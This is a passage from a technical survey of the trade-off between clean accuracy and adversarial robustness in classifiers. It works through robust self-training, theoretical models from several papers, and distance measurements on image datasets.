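Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper shows how bad this can get. With s stairs, the number of training examples grows in proportion to s, and the upper half of the staircase has a total probability of only c/s, so there is a fixed chance that the training set contains no example from it. When this happens, the augmented model's squared error there is on the order of s², which contributes about s to its average error. The standard model's error shrinks roughly as 1/s. The ratio of the two errors therefore grows at least as fast as s², even though a perfect robust predictor exists.

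A spline is a linear model in suitably transformed inputs, so Theorem 1 applies to it. The principal axes of Σ are then waves along the line. The slow waves, which describe the curve's overall shape, have larger variances than the fast waves, which describe local detail. When the least-bending curve adds the local detail needed to fit a nearby copy, its overall shape also changes. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that adversarial training makes image networks fit fine detail at the expense of coarse structure.

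The 2019 version of the staircase has noisy labels, and in its simulations the strength of the smoothness penalty was tuned separately for each method. With 40 examples, the robust model had a higher clean error than the standard one. The gap shrank as the training set grew and eventually reversed, because robust training also improves the model's predictions on rare points missing from its training set.

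If the true function is a flat line instead of a staircase, the robust model has lower clean error throughout. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in these examples only if robustness requires a more complicated function than a good approximate fit does. The 2020 paper proves more generally that clean error can increase a lot only if θ* is sufficiently longer than the standard solution.

A similar effect may explain why adversarial training changes clean error differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on MNIST, adversarial training gave lower clean error than standard training, most clearly with small training sets, and reached 91% robust accuracy with the full set. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean error, but the increase shrank as the training set grew. The staircase example makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has measured whether robust classifiers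 of photographs are more complicated in the relevant sense.

### Robust self-training

In the three-dimensional example, the augmented model went wrong because it treated both unknown parameters alike. A learner given the variances of the two inputs could have divided the sum better. Estimating these variances requires only unlabeled inputs.

Robust self-training (RST), which earlier work had used mainly to raise robust accuracy, uses this information indirectly. A standard model first assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabeled inputs, and a new model then trains on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples together. The new model's loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

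$$\alpha_1 L_{\text{std-lab}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{rob-lab}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{std-unlab}} + \alpha_4 L_{\text{rob-unlab}}$$

Two of the loss's four parts measure the ordinary loss, one on the labeled inputs and one on the unlabeled inputs. The other two measure the worst-case loss under attack on the same inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues weighted the ordinary and worst-case losses equally. They put 90% of the total weight on the unlabeled images when they used the full labeled set. With smaller labeled subsets they put less weight on the unlabeled images, because a standard model trained on fewer labels makes more mistakes in its pseudo-labels.

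In noiseless linear regression, the true parameters θ* have no loss on three of the four parts. These three become strict requirements, and the learner minimizes only the fourth:

| | Unaltered inputs | Inputs under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled | Fit the true values exactly | Give the same prediction after every permitted alteration |
| Unlabeled | Stay as close as possible to the pseudo-labels | Give the same prediction after every permitted alteration |

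Closeness to the pseudo-labels cannot be a strict requirement, because the standard model that produced them makes mistakes.

In the example, the strict requirements again fix the third parameter at 1 and the sum of the first two at 1. The standard model is (0, 0, 1). Among the models that meet the requirements, RST picks the one whose predictions on real inputs differ least from the standard model's. It therefore minimizes θ₁² + 10θ₂², which gives (10/11, 1/11, 1). Most of the sum goes to the first parameter because changing it affects predictions less.

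To compare the robust errors, suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution and the attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input or subtract it. Neither change affects the true value.

| Model | Parameters | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | about 3.6 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| RST | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper guarantees this pattern for every noiseless linear problem with unlimited unlabeled data:

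$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) \le L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{rob}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

The clean error of RST is never higher than that of the standard model, and an attack adds nothing to it.

The second part holds because the predictions of RST do not change under attack. The first part has a geometric explanation. On unlimited unlabeled data, the average squared difference between two models' predictions is

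$$(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})$$

This is a squared distance that weights directions exactly as the clean error does. RST picks the point closest to the standard model, by this distance, in the set of models that meet the strict requirements. The set is flat and contains θ*, so the standard model, the RST model and θ* form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the clean error of RST equals that of the standard model minus the squared distance between the two models. In the example, this is 1 − 10/11 = 1/11. (The published proof reaches the inequality by algebra.)

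The augmented model is also the closest point to the standard model in a flat set of permitted models, which in the example is the same set RST chooses from. But the augmented model is closest in ordinary distance, which counts all directions equally. If all inputs vary equally, this distance agrees with RST's, so perturbed copies are safe.

Theorem 2 also bears on a stricter test of whether the gap has closed, which is a comparison with a standard model that has the same extra data. The pseudo-labels can come from any model that fits the labeled examples exactly, including a better one found using the unlabeled data. RST is then at least as accurate as that model.

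Raghunathan and colleagues also describe an algorithm, similar to adversarial training, for computing the solution. It starts from the standard model and searches for a permitted alteration that changes the current prediction. It then refits the model with the added requirement that this alteration leave the prediction unchanged. Each requirement covers a new direction, so the algorithm stops after at most about d rounds.

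On CIFAR-10, RST with adversarial training reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy. Both were higher than with adversarial training alone, but clean accuracy was still lower than a standard model's.

### Noise and limited unlabeled data

Theorem 2 assumes that the labels contain no noise. If they are noisy, a model that fits them exactly may not be close to θ*. Suppose we add random noise with variance s² to the single label in the example. Apart from a term that both models share, the average clean error is still 1 for the standard model but becomes 1/11 + (10/11)s² for RST. Small amounts of noise therefore do little damage, and RST remains better on average as long as s² is below 1, when the noise is typically smaller than the true value. With more noise, RST is worse and the guarantee fails.

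RST also needs enough unlabeled data to estimate Σ. In the example, the true ratio between the variances is 10, but RST would still beat the standard model with any estimated ratio above about 2.3. With an estimated ratio of 1, its clean error would be 2.75, the same as the augmented model's.

*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) covers noise and limited data together. For robust regression with p inputs, n labeled and n₁ unlabeled examples, it gives a lower bound on the estimation error that is, up to constants, the larger of

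$$\frac{p\sigma^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{pR^2}{n+n_1}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and R measures the size of the parameters. Unlabeled examples reduce only the second quantity. The first depends on the number of labels, so with noisy labels no amount of unlabeled data can bring the error to zero. The bound concerns the error under attack, but it suggests that Theorem 2 is too optimistic about what unlabeled data alone can achieve.

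The simulated staircase had noise and a limited number of unlabeled points. With 1,000 unlabeled points, RST had about the same clean error as standard training and a lower robust error than either standard or robust training. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the tradeoff in this setting as "mostly" eliminated.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) proves that, for one particular estimator in the two-Gaussian model, on the order of √d additional unlabeled points can close the gap between standard and robust generalization. This fits the earlier results of Carmon and colleagues, but it concerns the extra error under attack, not the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

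RST also depends on the quality of its standard model. Theorem 2 guarantees only that RST will be no worse than this model, which is of little use if the model is poor. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) tested this on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. As the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 30% to around 50%, clean accuracy fell by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%.

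### Models that fit the data perfectly

The theorems cover only models that fit their training data exactly. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found that this perfect fit can itself be harmful. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on noiseless data with eight times as many input features as examples. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with training to a perfect fit.

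Some of the clean accuracy lost with small samples may therefore be recoverable without new data. This does not contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, since the underlying problem is still a shortage of examples.

### From regression to classification

Image recognition is a classification problem, so it matters whether the effect also appears in classification. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that it does for linear classifiers. In their model, the first input is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, so it determines the class. All other inputs are random noise. The attacker may change only the first input, by less than r/2, so its sign and the correct class stay the same.

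When there are fewer examples than inputs, the noise alone can separate the training examples. Standard training finds the boundary with the widest margin, which relies heavily on the first input because the classes are far apart along it. Adversarial training in effect moves every example closer to the boundary along the first input. That input then looks less useful, so the classifier relies more on noise.

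Clarysse and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. For 10,000 inputs with noise of standard deviation 1, r = 12 and a budget of 4.5, it yields approximately the following values, if we ignore small random fluctuations:

| Training examples | Standard training: clean / robust error | Adversarial training: clean / robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% / 26% | 26% / 44% |
| 500 | 0% / 2% | 2% / 31% |
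| 5,000 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 6% |

The difference in clean error falls from about 26 points to 2 and then to practically zero, as the small-sample explanation predicts. But adversarial training also has the higher robust error in every row, even though it is meant to lower that error. This happens because the attack targets the one informative input. In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 with an attack that covers a 2 × 2 patch of the image, Clarysse and colleagues also found that adversarial training had a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets, but a lower one on large subsets.

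In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) studied label-preserving attacks, which they restrict to alterations that leave the true classifier's score unchanged. These attacks can succeed only because the learned weights differ from the true ones. Under their main assumptions, no method learns the weights perfectly while the ratio of examples to inputs is finite, so some vulnerability always remains. As this ratio grows, the vulnerability shrinks faster than the usual robust error, which also counts alterations that change the true score. They do not measure the clean-accuracy gap, but their result supports the idea that mistakes under label-preserving attacks come from limited data.

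### Exact invariance

The argument rests on the assumption that no permitted alteration changes the correct answer. This is a very strong condition in linear regression, because an attacker who may change every input by up to ε can always change the true value xᵀθ*, unless θ* is zero. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore have to choose the permitted alterations to suit θ*, whereas adversarial training on images allows all changes up to size ε.

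Donhauser and colleagues point out that training on all label-preserving alterations is equivalent to knowing the direction of θ*. In the three-dimensional example, a learner that also had to ignore changes to the second input would find (1, 0, 1) exactly from one labeled example. The harmful cases are those where the alterations reveal only part of that direction.

The main counterexample, which does not make the assumption, comes from *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020). It uses a version of the two-Gaussian model with a linear loss and a limit on the size of each weight. In this model, an adversarially trained classifier uses an input only if that input's average signal in the training data is larger than ε. If ε is larger than the true signal, more data makes the classifier more likely to ignore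 the input, and the gap in clean loss keeps growing toward a positive limit.

If ε is smaller than the signal, the gap eventually falls to zero, but it grows at first because the standard classifier learns faster. When the noise is twice as large as the signal, the gap is certain to grow for about the first 6 training examples if ε is half the signal, and for about the first 24 if ε is 95% of it. A gap that widens as data are added therefore doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, and researchers who use too few examples could mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one.

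Chen and colleagues also simulated noisy regression with one normally distributed input variable. The gap grew with every added example up to 20, the largest number they tried, even for ε = 0.05. But with only one input variable, every change to it changes the true value, so these simulations don't meet the conditions of Theorems 1 and 2.

Raghunathan and colleagues make a similar reply to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), a related paper from the same group. They argue that a permanent gap arises only when the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, and that the temporary gap under weaker attacks is another small-sample effect. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also fits this division. It proves that clean accuracy is lost even with infinite data, in a setting where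 the most robust classifier differs from the most accurate one.

Even for label-preserving perturbations, the guarantee has been proved only for noiseless linear regression. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabeled data can eliminate the tradeoff in other settings.

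## The case that part of the loss remains with unlimited data

The small-sample explanation assumes that permitted changes never alter the correct answer, but in some learning problems they do. The most accurate classifier can then be easy to attack while the most robust one makes more mistakes, so even someone who knew the data distribution exactly would have to choose between the two. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example.

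### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

The example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that looks only at x₁ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance because its signal η is far smaller than its noise. Averaging all d weak features keeps the signal at η but reduces the noise to 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, the sign of the average matches the class 99.9% of the time.

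Now let an attacker change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. This is far too little to flip x₁. But subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features now follow exactly the distribution of the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

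The proof follows how often a classifier contradicts its weak features, meaning that it answers with the opposite of the class whose distribution they follow. Let a be the probability of this when x₁ agrees with the weak features, and b the probability when x₁ disagrees. On clean inputs the weak features follow the correct class, so contradicting them is always a mistake. Under attack they follow the wrong class, so contradicting them is the only way to be right. The attack also swaps how often x₁ agrees with them:

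$$\text{clean error} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

Since p is at least ½, each term on the right is at most p/(1−p) times the matching term on the left, which gives the bound.

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ attains. The proof does not depend on how the classifier was found, so a larger network, a better training method or more data cannot raise these limits.

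A second theorem applies to linear classifiers trained on this problem with a standard margin-based loss, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. At p = 0.95, adversarial training therefore loses more than 4 points of clean accuracy, and more data cannot recover them. Adversarial training ignores the weak features because the attacker can change their signal from η to −η, so any weight on them raises the worst-case loss.

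The lasting loss comes from perturbations that change the best guess of the label from the input, even though the label y stays the same. For a typical input of class +1 with x₁ = +1, the evidence favors +1 by about a billion to one before the attack and −1 by about three million to one after it, so even an ideal observer would be fooled. This is why the argument of Raghunathan and colleagues does not apply here, although it does apply to the two-Gaussian model when the attack budget is smaller than the signal. Tsipras and colleagues agree that unlimited data removes the trade-off in that case.

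The same paper also looked for fragile features in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results match the theory well, but they cover only linear classifiers, which cannot clean up their inputs before using them.

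### When attacks reach the other class

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. The input is a random point between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between the negative and the positive class. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100%, because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into a neighboring strip. A classifier that always predicts the positive class has a clean and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The solution to the TRADES objective moves from the first classifier to the second as the weight β goes from zero to infinity.

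In this example, the attack changes the correct answer, and no amount of data can help. But an attack that changes some answers does not always create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the attacker could move points by less than a quarter of a strip's width, the accurate classifier would still get points near the edges wrong under attack, but no other classifier would get fewer wrong.

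Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found a similar division for Gaussian classes. Their main results concern an attacker who may move a point by a total distance of at most ε (the ℓ2 norm). Suppose the class centers lie at distance m on either side of a midpoint, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a share π of the points belongs to class +1. A linear classifier measures how far a point lies along the line between the centers and compares this with a threshold. The attack moves every point ε toward the other class, so it has the same effect as replacing m by m − ε. For ε below m, the best thresholds are

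$$c_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}, \qquad c_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{2(m-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If the classes are equally common, both thresholds are zero and there is no trade-off, even though the attack carries some points across the boundary. If one class is rarer, the robust threshold lies closer to the rare class. For example, with m = 2, ε = 1 and a rare class of 10%, the two classifiers compare as follows:

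| Threshold chosen for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rare class missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 91.3% | 7% |
| Robust accuracy | 98.1% | 93.0% | 18% |

Clean accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, but nearly all the new mistakes are on the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when the classes are unbalanced, no classifier minimizes both clean and adversarial error, whatever the training method or the amount of data.

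CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so this cause is absent there. With three classes, however, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are balanced. Dobriban and colleagues describe three Gaussian classes in a row, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, where a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the most accurate one. The middle class can be attacked from both sides, so it is harder to defend. The same happens with equal shares when the centers are at −2, 0 and 2 and the attack can shift an input by up to 0.5. Never predicting the middle class then raises robust accuracy from 59% to 62% and lowers clean accuracy from 79% to 65%.

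The kind of attack also matters. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each input by up to ε. Against this attack, the most robust linear classifier for two balanced classes gives each input a weight equal to its signal minus ε, or zero if the signal is smaller than ε. The most accurate classifier uses the full signal as the weight. If one input has a signal of 2 and a hundred have a signal of 0.3, all with noise of 1, and ε is 0.5, the most accurate classifier has 99.98% clean and about 20% robust accuracy. The most robust one uses only the first input and has 97.7% clean and 93.3% robust accuracy. This resembles the example of Tsipras and colleagues, except that the reliable feature here is also Gaussian.

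### The exact trade-off in linear regression

In regression the correct answer is a number, so almost any change to the input changes it. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out the consequences exactly for independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1. The value to predict is y = xᵀθ₀ plus noise with variance σ². The attacker may move x by a total distance of ε, which shifts the prediction xᵀθ by up to ε‖θ‖. The worst-case error is therefore the ordinary error plus ε‖θ‖. Squaring and averaging gives

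$$\text{clean risk} = \sigma^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

$$\text{robust risk} = \text{clean risk} + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|\,\sqrt{\text{clean risk}}$$

The clean risk is lowest at θ₀. The robust risk also penalizes the length of θ, so its minimum is at a shorter vector. Javanmard and colleagues show that every model on the best possible trade-off curve has the form θ₀/(1+γ), where γ grows with the weight on robustness. If θ₀ has length 1, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.5, the most robust model is θ₀ shrunk to about 52% of its length. This shrinkage lowers the robust risk from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises the clean risk from 1 to 1.23.

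With any label noise, every budget ε above zero creates a trade-off. Without noise, the formulas imply that θ₀ minimizes both risks as long as ε is at most √(2/π), about 0.80, because moving away from θ₀ increases ordinary error more than it reduces vulnerability. A lasting loss in this model therefore requires attacks that change the true value, together with either label noise or a budget above that threshold.

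The training objective also contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. It compares the prediction for an altered input with the original value y, even though the true value has changed with the input, so it penalizes a model that correctly follows the true value. The choice of training algorithm does not explain the loss, however. Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training reaches the best possible tradeoff curve as the number of examples per parameter grows, if the perturbation budget used in training is chosen suitably.

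### Classifiers that are too simple

Some loss can also remain with unlimited data when perturbations never change the correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a case where a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but the learner searches only among classifiers too simple to include it.

In the first of two constructions, each of n coordinates equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ½. A linear classifier that adds up 10,000 coordinates is right on 97.7% of clean inputs, because the total averages about 200 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 100. The attacker can shift this total by 5,000, so the classifier's robust accuracy is practically zero. Using fewer coordinates makes the classifier harder to attack but less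 accurate. With a single coordinate, clean and robust accuracy are both 51%.

For linear classifiers that add up any subset of the coordinates, Nakkiran proves that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

where γ is a constant that depends on ε but not on n. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error approaches 100%. As in the similar model of Schmidt and colleagues, rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 first removes the problem, and robust accuracy then equals the clean accuracy of 97.7%.

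Chen and colleagues analyze nearly the same setting in their second model, where each coordinate is +θ or −θ and has an average signal of θτ. Here τ measures how strongly the coordinate is tied to the label. They prove that if ε is at least θτ, the gap in clean loss between the robust and standard linear classifiers trends upward as examples are added and never closes. With Nakkiran's numbers, θτ is only 0.02. For ε between 0.02 and 1, rounding each coordinate to +θ or −θ would still defeat the attacker, so the restriction to linear classifiers causes the whole loss.

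Nakkiran's second construction has no trivial fix like rounding. The input contains a string z of n bits and one extra coordinate that gives the answer g(z) faintly, as 0 or ε. A standard classifier can read the answer from this coordinate. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits. If g is hard enough, this takes time exponential in n, and any faster classifier does hardly better than guessing under attack. Nakkiran concedes that such an extreme function is unlikely in nature, but points out that g only needs to be hard for the networks in use.

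This account may apply to CIFAR-10. The main evidence against it is the network that classified every training image correctly under attack, but that result shows only that the network had enough capacity to fit 50,000 images. Being robust on all images of the same kind may take more capacity. Larger networks do lose less clean accuracy, as Nakkiran would predict. If the class of models is the obstacle, more data will help only when combined with larger or different networks.

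### How the gap moves as data are added

The results so far concern the limit of unlimited data. Experiments always stop somewhere short of it, so it matters what the gap does on the way. In the Gaussian model of Chen and colleagues, adversarial training ignores any input whose measured signal is below ε, while ordinary training gives every input its full weight. The loss is minus the score that the classifier gives to the correct class. For weights between −1 and 1 and inputs with signals μⱼ and noise σⱼ, the average gap in clean loss after n examples is

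$$g_n = \sum_j \mu_j\left[\,2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n\,\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n\,(\mu_j+\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n\,(\mu_j-\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. The table applies this to one input with μ = 1 and σ = 2. It shows the average clean score, which can be at most 1.

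| Training examples | Standard | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At ε = 0.9 the gap grows from 0.03 to almost 0.4 before it shrinks to 0.02, although every increase in data improves the robust classifier. If all inputs have the same signal and noise, it is certain to grow as long as

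$$n < \max\left\{\tfrac32,\; 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

which is about 18 examples here. This period becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. At ε = 1.2, where the attack is stronger than the signal, the score peaks at about four examples and then falls toward zero. This lasting loss again comes from attacks that change the answer, since they can carry the center of one class past the midpoint.

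The formula above corrects an error in the published proofs. When an input's measured signal is below ε, Chen and colleagues give that input a full weight of the wrong sign, but the best weight is zero. The correction halves the gap but leaves the thresholds unchanged. It matters more for *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, which uses the same step to study the robust classifier's own clean loss. That paper reports that more data always helps when the attacker is weak, helps only after a setback when the attacker is medium, and eventually hurts when the attacker is strong. With the correct weights, more data always helps in this model if ε is below every signal, so the setback disappears, but more data still eventually hurts when the attacker is strong.

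Another reservation is that this loss measures the size of the score, and a lower score does not necessarily mean more mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs like the one in the table. With ε = 0.9 and 16 examples, the robust classifier uses only about 580 of those inputs, but they are enough to classify practically every clean point correctly. The gap in accuracy is practically zero even though the gap in loss is near its largest.

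Simulations that measure classification error show that more data can increase clean error. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* includes one with two balanced Gaussian classes on a line, where μ and σ are both 1 and the classifier is a single threshold. For ε up to 0.5, clean error fell with more data after the first three examples. For ε between 0.7 and 1, it rose for a while and then fell, and for ε above 1 it kept rising. This is consistent with Dobriban and colleagues' result for balanced classes, where adversarial training causes no permanent loss if ε is smaller than μ.

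The same paper reports a rising clean loss for a two-input support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with a margin-based loss) at ε = 0.7, although both signals were 1. The training objective is probably the cause. The two inputs are interchangeable, so with unlimited data the robust classifier weights them equally, which gives the best possible clean accuracy. But adversarial training also shrinks both weights, which raises the margin-based loss without changing any predictions.

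The paper's "Manhattan model" proves that more data can increase the number of mistakes. It has N locations in a row, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height at each location, which stays at zero unless a training example requires it to move. If ε is below 2μ, the boundary never moves far enough to cause a clean error. If ε is above 2μ, making one point robust pushes the boundary past the point of the other class, so the classifier misclassifies one of the two points at every location it has seen. With ten locations, the expected clean error is 5% after one example, about 33% after ten, and close to 50% in the long run. Adversarial training does worse here with more data because the robust solution is less accurate, and a classifier trained on little data has not yet reached it.

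In regression, too, the gap goes from negative to positive as data are added. According to Javanmard and colleagues, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the clean risk when there are fewer examples than parameters, because the penalty on large coefficients keeps the model from fitting noise. With ten examples per parameter, this benefit almost disappears, and the clean risk soon rises as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues prove that with one normally distributed input and one example, the expected gap is minus infinity, because ordinary regression sometimes divides by a number close to zero.

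Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar pattern on images. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, mostly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the robust networks fell behind the standard ones, including on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet (a large photograph collection). But Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap on CIFAR-10 shrink with more images. Neither result shows what would happen with unlimited data, because a gap that widens at first may later close, and one that shrinks may level off above zero.

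Tsipras and colleagues also tested whether the loss arises only because adversarial training never uses clean images. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with batches that were half clean and half altered. Compared with training on altered images only, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, still 7.5 points below the standard network's 92.2%, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

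### The reply from human vision

People recognize the objects in photographs and do not notice changes of 8/255 in pixel values. Nakkiran takes this as evidence that a robust and accurate image classifier exists, and rejects the view that the task itself forces a trade-off.

The reply is convincing against some of the models above. In the strip example, and against the strongest attackers in the Gaussian models, no classifier does much better than guessing under attack. If photographs were like that, people could not be robust either. The reply does not affect Nakkiran's constructions, which assume that a robust classifier exists but that simple models cannot represent it.

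The reply that people are both accurate and robust is weaker against the example of Tsipras and colleagues. In that example, someone who used only the reliable feature would have 95% accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, and would seem both accurate and robust. Another classifier could still reach 99.9% on clean inputs by using features that this person ignores. To refute the model, people would have to match the clean accuracy of the best standard classifiers, and Tsipras and colleagues note that on some benchmarks people do not. The reply is weaker for the same reason against the examples of unbalanced Gaussian classes and noisy regression, where the most robust solution gives up only part of the accuracy.

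Tsipras and colleagues add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using those features. This claim is weaker than their theorem, because if the reliable features contain all the information needed, a sufficiently flexible network could learn to use them from enough examples, and the loss would again depend on data and model size. A permanent loss of the kind they prove requires that the most probable class of some photographs actually changes within the perturbation budget.

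## Whether the allowed perturbations change the correct answer

For CIFAR-10, much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. If this never happens, enough data could in principle restore the lost clean accuracy. Otherwise, no classifier can be perfectly robust, and some of the loss may be permanent.

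### Distances between photographs

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found the nearest training image with a different label for every training and test image. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure that the attacker's budget ε limits. An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart, because each can be moved by at most ε toward the other. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

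| Dataset | Budget ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out 3 of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images of different classes differ by about 54 steps, and an attacker can reduce that gap by at most 16.

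Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists if photographs of different classes are always at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a photograph by less than r. The classifier gives every picture the class of the nearest photograph. An altered photograph of a horse is still less than r from a horse and more than r from every photograph of another class, so the classifier still labels it "horse". For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 steps, more than three times the usual budget. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, and that the example of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply because its classes overlap.

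The theorem requires separation between all photographs that could occur, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare because none appear in the test sets. In high dimensions, however, a sample can look well separated even if the classes overlap, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. With 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06, the two closest points of different classes in a sample of 50,000 would be about 4.4 apart, or 36 times 2ε, because two independent points almost always differ widely in at least one feature. Such a sample would pass the separation test by a wider margin than any of the four image datasets, yet no classifier for that problem can be both 99% accurate and robust.

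The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the classifier, since its rule requires knowing every possible photograph in advance. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it reached 99.8% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. They then added dropout, which is used to reduce overfitting and randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of TRADES (with β = 3) from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The clean-accuracy gap to a standard network trained in the same way shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 8.3 to 7.4 points, and robust accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.0%. So part of the loss came from poor generalization, and dropout recovered it without new data.

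### Computed limits on robust error

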